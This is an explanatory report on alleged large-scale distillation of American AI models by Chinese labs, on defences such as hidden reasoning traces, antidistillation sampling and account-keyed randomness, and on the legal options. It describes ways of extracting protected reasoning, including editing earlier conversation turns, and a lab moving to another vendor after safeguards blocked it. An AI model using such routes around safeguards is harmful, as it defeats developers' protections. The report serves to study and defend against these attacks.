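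Not every exchange became training data, either. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to build its research software, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. But even if the estimate is 25 times too high, Alibaba would have got 60 to 150 billion tokens in three months, at least three times Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. That is enough to substantially affect a model's post-training. Whether it did depends on the quality of the text and on what Alibaba could have used instead.

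### The case that extraction is central

The House Homeland Security Committee report of November 2026 finds that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Anthropic had made nearly the same claim in February. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

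The House investigation was mostly about Americans who use Chinese models. The committees collected records from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. Their information on how Chinese models are trained came from other sources, including classified briefings and a September notice from three US security agencies. In the same finding, the committees say that American firms help supply the data for Chinese models. If so, part of the progress comes from data that the developers bought.

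In a joint 2026 advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation "the critical core" of six companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also say DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation.

The scale of the campaigns is reasonable evidence that the companies valued the text. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But a company may put this much effort into saving a few months, so the scale doesn't show that the companies would have failed without the text.

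The agencies name a dozen models as sources of training data for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. These four came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later updates of R1 and V3. The listed models that were available in time, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, don't produce long reasoning traces, so the original R1 can't have learned its most important skill from them.

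Moonshot had little time to distill Claude Fable 5 into Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026. Moonshot announced K3 five weeks later, on July 16. That is long enough to add examples late in post-training, but Moonshot had probably finished pretraining before Fable 5 launched. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claim and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

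### The case that it helps unevenly

Lambert thinks distillation helps a lot with some skills and little with others. A lab with no training pipeline for a skill can improve very quickly by collecting examples from the model that is best at it. In early 2026, that made Claude valuable for agent tasks, but less so for mathematics, where many models were already good enough to serve as teachers.

Using the text well is also hard. Lambert points out that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse for no obvious reason, as happened in the experiments on teacher choice. He concludes that distillation is not a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' post-training, and doubts that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months.

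Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is another reason not to give distillation most of the credit. In RLVR the model learns from its own attempts, so a competitor's traces mainly supply the cold start, and R1-Zero showed that a developer can skip that step. A follower that lost access to American models could sample many answers from its own model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on those. This would use more compute at the start, but the follower would have to do the harder work of building varied tasks and reliable checkers with or without that access.

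But American models can help with that work too. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning environments, and Zhipu used it to write tasks and tests. A follower's own reinforcement learning may therefore depend partly on a competitor's model, even if it never copies that model's answers. This help is more like hiring a good engineer than distillation in the usual sense, and estimates of distillation's effect can differ a lot depending on whether they include it.

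### What a tenfold shortage of compute means

Epoch AI approaches the question through compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A follower could make up for having less compute by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. Each of these helps close the gap only if it benefits the follower more than the leader.

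Epoch AI doubts that better methods explain the catching up. Chinese laboratories have produced important methods, including some of DeepSeek's techniques for attention and reinforcement learning, but the leaders have more compute for experiments and can read the followers' papers. Distillation helps the follower more than the leader, because the follower benefits from a model that someone else paid to develop.

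The evidence for how much compute distillation saves is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH, which mainly shows that the estimate depends on the test. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth as many training tokens, but only part of that gain came from distillation. People preferred GPT-5 to its much cheaper mini version in only about 56% of comparisons, though mini versions do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation saves compute several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold.

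If the saving is fourfold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute performs like one with two fifths. That is a big improvement, but it still leaves the follower short of compute. The saving may also apply to only part of the compute budget. Suppose a follower uses three quarters of its compute on experiments and one quarter on final training runs. Cutting the compute for final runs by a factor of four reduces the total by only 19%. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A teacher's outputs may also make some experiments unnecessary by showing which approaches work, so the true saving is probably larger than 19%.

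The size of the compute shortage matters just as much. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of roughly five to one. A several-fold saving in compute could make up for most of that gap. The ratio between individual companies is more relevant to a single training run, and a large company such as Alibaba may be much less short of compute than MiniMax.

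### Does the copy fall short of the original?

The White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models lack the full performance of the originals but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". If that fully described the effect of distillation, distillation would mostly make followers look closer to the frontier than they are.

*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) offers a counterexample. Lebovic tested models on ten security scenarios based on flaws that his team had found and kept private, including one that allowed account takeovers at a large American bank. Zhipu's GLM 5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus, as did Qwen 3.6 Plus. The earlier Qwen 3.5 had done very badly on the same scenarios despite good scores on public benchmarks, so the test can evidently expose a model that is good only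 at benchmarks.

GLM 5.1's result shows that an alleged copy can beat its alleged original on real work. Either Zhipu added a good deal through its own training, or GLM 5.1 learned less from Opus than its accusers believe, and in both cases distillation deserves less of the credit. But the test covered only ten scenarios in one field, and Opus's safeguards may have hurt its performance. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also beat GLM 5.1, so the result doesn't put Zhipu at the frontier.

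### What would show cause and effect

A direct test would be to train two copies of a follower's model, one with American outputs and one with the same amount of text from the follower's own models, and compare them on held-out benchmarks. No Chinese developer has published such a comparison. DeepSeek ran a similar experiment with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that imitation beat reinforcement learning, but the teacher was DeepSeek's own R1 and the student was much smaller. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

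Benchmark trends can't show how much distillation contributed. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmark data can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering, which it also credits. Its own estimates show the gap growing during 2025, although the agencies date the distillation campaigns from late 2024. If distillation were the main influence on the gap, one would expect the gap to have shrunk, but the leaders may have advanced even faster.

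A Chinese model can introduce itself as Claude without having been distilled from it. The web now contains many pages of Claude's writing, and a model can pick up the name from them in pretraining. Anthropic also reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, so a customer who thought Moonshot's Kimi had called itself Claude may have been talking to Claude. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days.

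This forwarding could also have distorted test results for anyone who reached the models through the companies' own services. It did not affect CAISI's tests of open-weight models, because CAISI ran the models on its own servers.

Researchers have also compared the words and phrases that models overuse. Epoch AI notes that one such analysis seems to show that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch is unsure how much weight to give this, because it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. A shared style can show that one model trained on another's outputs, but Gudibande and colleagues showed in 2023 that models pick up style far more easily than ability.

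A follower's weaknesses might be more informative. If followers get their abilities from American models, they should be weak where those models refuse to help. Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 and K3 were all weak at cybersecurity, but V4 was also weak at abstract puzzles and at porting software, which American models don't refuse to do. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored the same as V4 on CAISI's hacking puzzles, even though OpenAI had unrestricted access to its own larger models. The difficulty of the tasks therefore explains these weaknesses at least as well as refusals do.

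Zhipu's next model provides the best circumstantial evidence for distillation. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to another American company's leading model. GLM-5.3 then more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. Such a large gain in the skill Zhipu had tried to collect is hard to dismiss as coincidence. But Zhipu had also built its own hacking challenges from public data. These are well suited to RLVR because a program can check whether a model has solved them, and RLVR could have produced some or most of the improvement.

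GLM-5.3 also shows that a developer can catch up with a particular model without having access to it. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public and saw no attempts to distil it. About five months after announcing Mythos Preview, the company described GLM-5.3 as similar to it at building complete exploits. Zhipu may have trained on the outputs of weaker models, but it can't have copied this level of skill from Mythos Preview.

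The most convincing evidence would come from a follower that lost access to American models and had to develop its next model without them. That hasn't happened yet. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic attributed a total of 16 million exchanges to the companies in its February report and about 190 million in its September one. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, after American companies had tightened their defences, but Moonshot could have collected the training data for it months earlier.

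## Can developers stop their outputs from being used as training data?

The surest way to stop competitors from training on a model's outputs is to withhold the model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But sales pay for the next model, so developers look for ways to sell answers that customers can use but competitors can't learn much from. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made it much harder to copy their models' reasoning. Competitors can still learn from the answers, and defences that limit this also tend to lower the answers' quality.

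### What a summary still gives away

A customer with a broken program wants to know what was wrong, how the model found it and why the fix works. The same explanation teaches a student model how to find other bugs. Allouah and colleagues point out that this trade-off applies to every rich output, including tool use, corrections and feedback on someone else's work, so hiding reasoning traces addresses only part of the problem.

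Reasoning traces are still the natural output to withhold first, because many customers care mainly about the answer. Developers commonly return a summary instead of the full trace. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* reports that, in Anthropic's test, a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. This 8.6-point difference is slightly larger than the 7 points by which DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark in CAISI's tests. It measures how much a distiller loses without the full traces, but not how much the student learned from the summaries.

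OpenAI ran a similar comparison in cybersecurity, training copies of one base model on either exact traces or summaries and final answers. The copies trained on exact traces generally scored higher, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). In mathematics, Allouah and colleagues found that a small student model learned less from commercial models' summaries than it would have from full traces, but still a useful amount. They also cite work in which a separate model learned to reconstruct detailed reasoning from a summary and an answer.

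Hiding reasoning traces also hurts customers. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents, because the trace is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions.

### Text that is harder to learn from

A developer that wants to show its model's reasoning can instead try to make the text less useful for training. Antidistillation sampling (ADS), which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes the teacher less likely to choose a token if training on that token would help a student improve at the task the developer wants to protect. The developer doesn't know which model a competitor will train, so it estimates this effect using a small model of its own, called a proxy student.

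Allouah and colleagues treat this as a game. The teacher may change its outputs, but only by a limited amount, or customers would leave. The student can't invent new data, but it can give some of the released examples more weight than others, also within a limit. Both limits are KL divergences. Let v be the value of answer y to prompt x as training data, P the original teacher's probabilities, R the probabilities of the version that customers use, and W the mixture of examples that the student effectively trains on. The best responses are

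W(y | x) ∝ R(y | x) · exp(ηv)

R(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) · exp(−λv)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The first is the student's best response to a given teacher, and the second is the teacher's best response to a given student. The student favours valuable examples and the teacher avoids them. The constants η and λ set how strongly each side reacts, and they grow as its limit loosens. The exponential form appears because, for a given KL divergence, it changes the average value by the largest possible amount.

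ADS fits this scheme if v is the amount by which a small training step on the answer would reduce the student's loss. Estimating that for every token is slow, so the researchers tried a cheaper measure, v = log P − log Q, where Q stands for the proxy student's probabilities. The value is high when the teacher finds an answer much more likely than the proxy does. Substituting it into the teacher's response gives

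R ∝ P^(1−λ) · Q^λ

They call this rule Product-of-Experts (PoE) and in practice apply it token by token. Suppose a teacher gives a clever next step a probability of 0.8 and a plodding one 0.2, while the proxy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With λ at 0.65, the released model takes the clever step only 28% of the time.

### A student that chooses its examples

Earlier tests of such defences used a passive student, which gives every example equal weight. Allouah and colleagues also trained an adaptive one, which weights examples by exp(ηv). The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives scores in percent and how long the teacher took to write its answers compared with using no defence.

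| Test | Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K | PoE | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6 |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| MATH | ADS | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9 |
| MATH | PoE | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3 |

Against ADS, the adaptive student scored about 50% higher than the passive one on both tests, in relative terms. Against PoE, it scored 26% higher on GSM8K and 44% higher on MATH, where the scores are low and noisy. Reweighting made almost no difference without a defence, so it seems to work by undoing the defence's damage rather than by making the student a better learner in general.

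On GSM8K, ADS lowered the accuracy of both the teacher and the adaptive student by 5 points. Paying customers therefore lost about as much accuracy as the distiller, and each answer took nearly three times as long. The defense may work less well in practice, because this student only reweighted text it already had, and a real competitor could also ask the teacher new questions.

ADS damages the traces as well as the scores. One trace began normally and then repeated the word "raiding" line after line. A Claude model rated PoE's traces easier to follow, and a person who rated 30 of the traces as a check mostly agreed with it. ADS was also sensitive to the choice of proxy. With a smaller proxy and the same settings, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21% until the researchers retuned the settings.

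Another defence, trace rewriting, seemed much stronger. Its developers reported that it cut a student model's GSM8K score from 57.7% to 8.6% while the teacher's accuracy rose slightly. Allouah and colleagues examined the released data and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2, which would leave customers almost no reasoning to check.

PoE may also be less suitable for a frontier model than these results suggest. It suppresses text that is likely under the teacher but not under a weaker model. This does little harm on grade-school problems because there are many easy ways to reach the answer. On a hard research or programming task, however, the customer may be paying for the steps that a weaker model would be unlikely to produce.

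### The same luck for every account

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) avoids that drawback by leaving the model's probabilities unchanged. A model uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens, and normally each request gets new ones. Under this method, LADS, the random numbers depend on the question's topic and on how many times the account has asked about it. An ordinary customer can't notice any difference, because each answer still follows the model's usual probabilities and repeated answers are still independent. But two accounts that ask the same question as their first on a topic get the same answer.

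LADS hurts a distiller that spreads its requests over many accounts. In the simplest version, which ignores the prompts, suppose K accounts each collect T answers. Normally, the bound on the difference between the student's error on its training data and its error on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). With LADS, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, because every account collects the same T answers. Fifty accounts with 1,000 requests each would supply 1,000 different answers instead of 50,000, and the bound would be about seven times larger.

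For real prompts, the loss depends on how many kinds of question the task includes. LADS should work best against a distiller who samples many answers to similar problems, and less well against one who wants a single answer to each of a million different problems. The researchers focus on narrow tasks because a distiller can use all its requests on one valuable skill, and Anthropic has reported campaigns that targeted only a few such skills. In their experiments, student models that learned mathematics and code from a large Qwen3.5 model did worse under LADS. A single account that makes many requests still gets good data under LADS, so a developer would still have to find and limit such accounts.

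### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Developers have mostly tried to restrict access to their models' reasoning rather than change what the models write. In February 2026, Anthropic described classifiers that screen its traffic for signs of distillation, and stricter checks on educational, research and startup accounts. It also shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers.

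When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it sent requests that looked like distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to the *Claude Opus 4.8* page of jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. This fallback protects only what Fable 5 can do that the weaker model can't. Anthropic's own test student reached 80.4% when trained on Opus 4.8's full traces, though a distiller would normally get only the model's summaries.

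Fable 5 also launched with safeguards that limited its usefulness without notifying the user. Anthropic aimed these at people using Claude to develop competing frontier models, though they are sometimes described as a defence against distillation. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic contrasts them with its visible measures for "distillation attempts" and estimates that the invisible safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic withdrew them the same month.

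The next change concerned conversations with several turns. Claude's API returns its reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue that reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that customers could get Claude to reveal the reasoning by editing earlier parts of the conversation. The API now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a block differ from those that produced it. The rule first applied to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, and covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

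Honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten a long history or add a tool halfway through a task. They now have to use Anthropic's own features for this or let the API drop the affected reasoning, and dropping it can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes.

A separate two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning and reportedly wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. A business that makes a million legitimate requests could therefore pay for up to 1,000 that were wrongly blocked.

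OpenAI has made similar changes. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's API drops the model's earlier reasoning if someone edits the messages before it, and that classifiers check the text a model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If the 0.2% rate held for real attackers, a million attempts would still produce about 2,000 reasoning traces, so OpenAI also needs to limit the number of attempts. 新智元 reports that OpenAI bans thousands of coordinated accounts in a typical week, and sometimes tens of thousands.

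### What a 90% cut leaves

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the more exact claim that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Anthropic produced this figure itself and can count only the extraction it detects. The figure also excludes whatever distillers learn from ordinary answers and summaries.

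The difference between a 90% and a 99% cut in extraction matters. Suppose a developer extracts 100 billion tokens of reasoning every three months, which is within the low estimate for all the text Alibaba collected between May and July. A 90% cut would leave 10 billion, more than twice what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. A 99% cut would leave 1 billion, too little to repeat that project in three months. Neither cut would stop a follower that wanted only a few thousand traces for a cold start.

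These defences also reduce a developer's revenue in the short run, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of paid requests. It wants other companies to adopt similar measures, because distillers can otherwise switch to a less protected model, as Zhipu allegedly did when Fable's safeguards blocked it.

### What the law covers

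Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from distilling Claude without permission, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that adversarial distillation often breaks a developer's terms or licence. Legal claims other than breach of contract are harder to make. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) rules out copyright, because an AI system can't be an author and the student model doesn't copy the teacher model's code, and finds that patents fit no better.

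Trade-secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. Sokhansanj therefore thinks a trade-secret claim would very probably fail. In July, Sokhansanj added that the case would be different if distillers obtained full private reasoning chains, but saw no evidence that they had. Since then, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* has described an effort, beginning in early July, to extract its models' protected reasoning. Encrypted traces look much more like a secret than published answers do, so hiding them may have improved developers' legal position as well as their technical one, though a court might disagree.

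Developers might also be able to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough to violate the act, but Sokhansanj thinks a distiller might violate it by using false identities to return after a ban. The developer would also have to show who did it. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in generated text, may help. Diao and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers detected a teacher's watermark in a student even when only a small part of the student's training text carried it.

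In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would sanction foreign distillers. In November, OpenAI was still urging Congress to pass legislation and strengthen export controls, 新智元 reports. The Commerce Department can already restrict exports to a company by putting it on the Entity List, as it has done with Z.ai, but a listing doesn't give American developers any rights over their models' outputs.

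Sokhansanj argues against creating such rights, because the leading developers also learned from other people's work. In a lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". A law broad enough to stop Alibaba from training on Claude's answers could also apply to American companies that do the same on a smaller scale.
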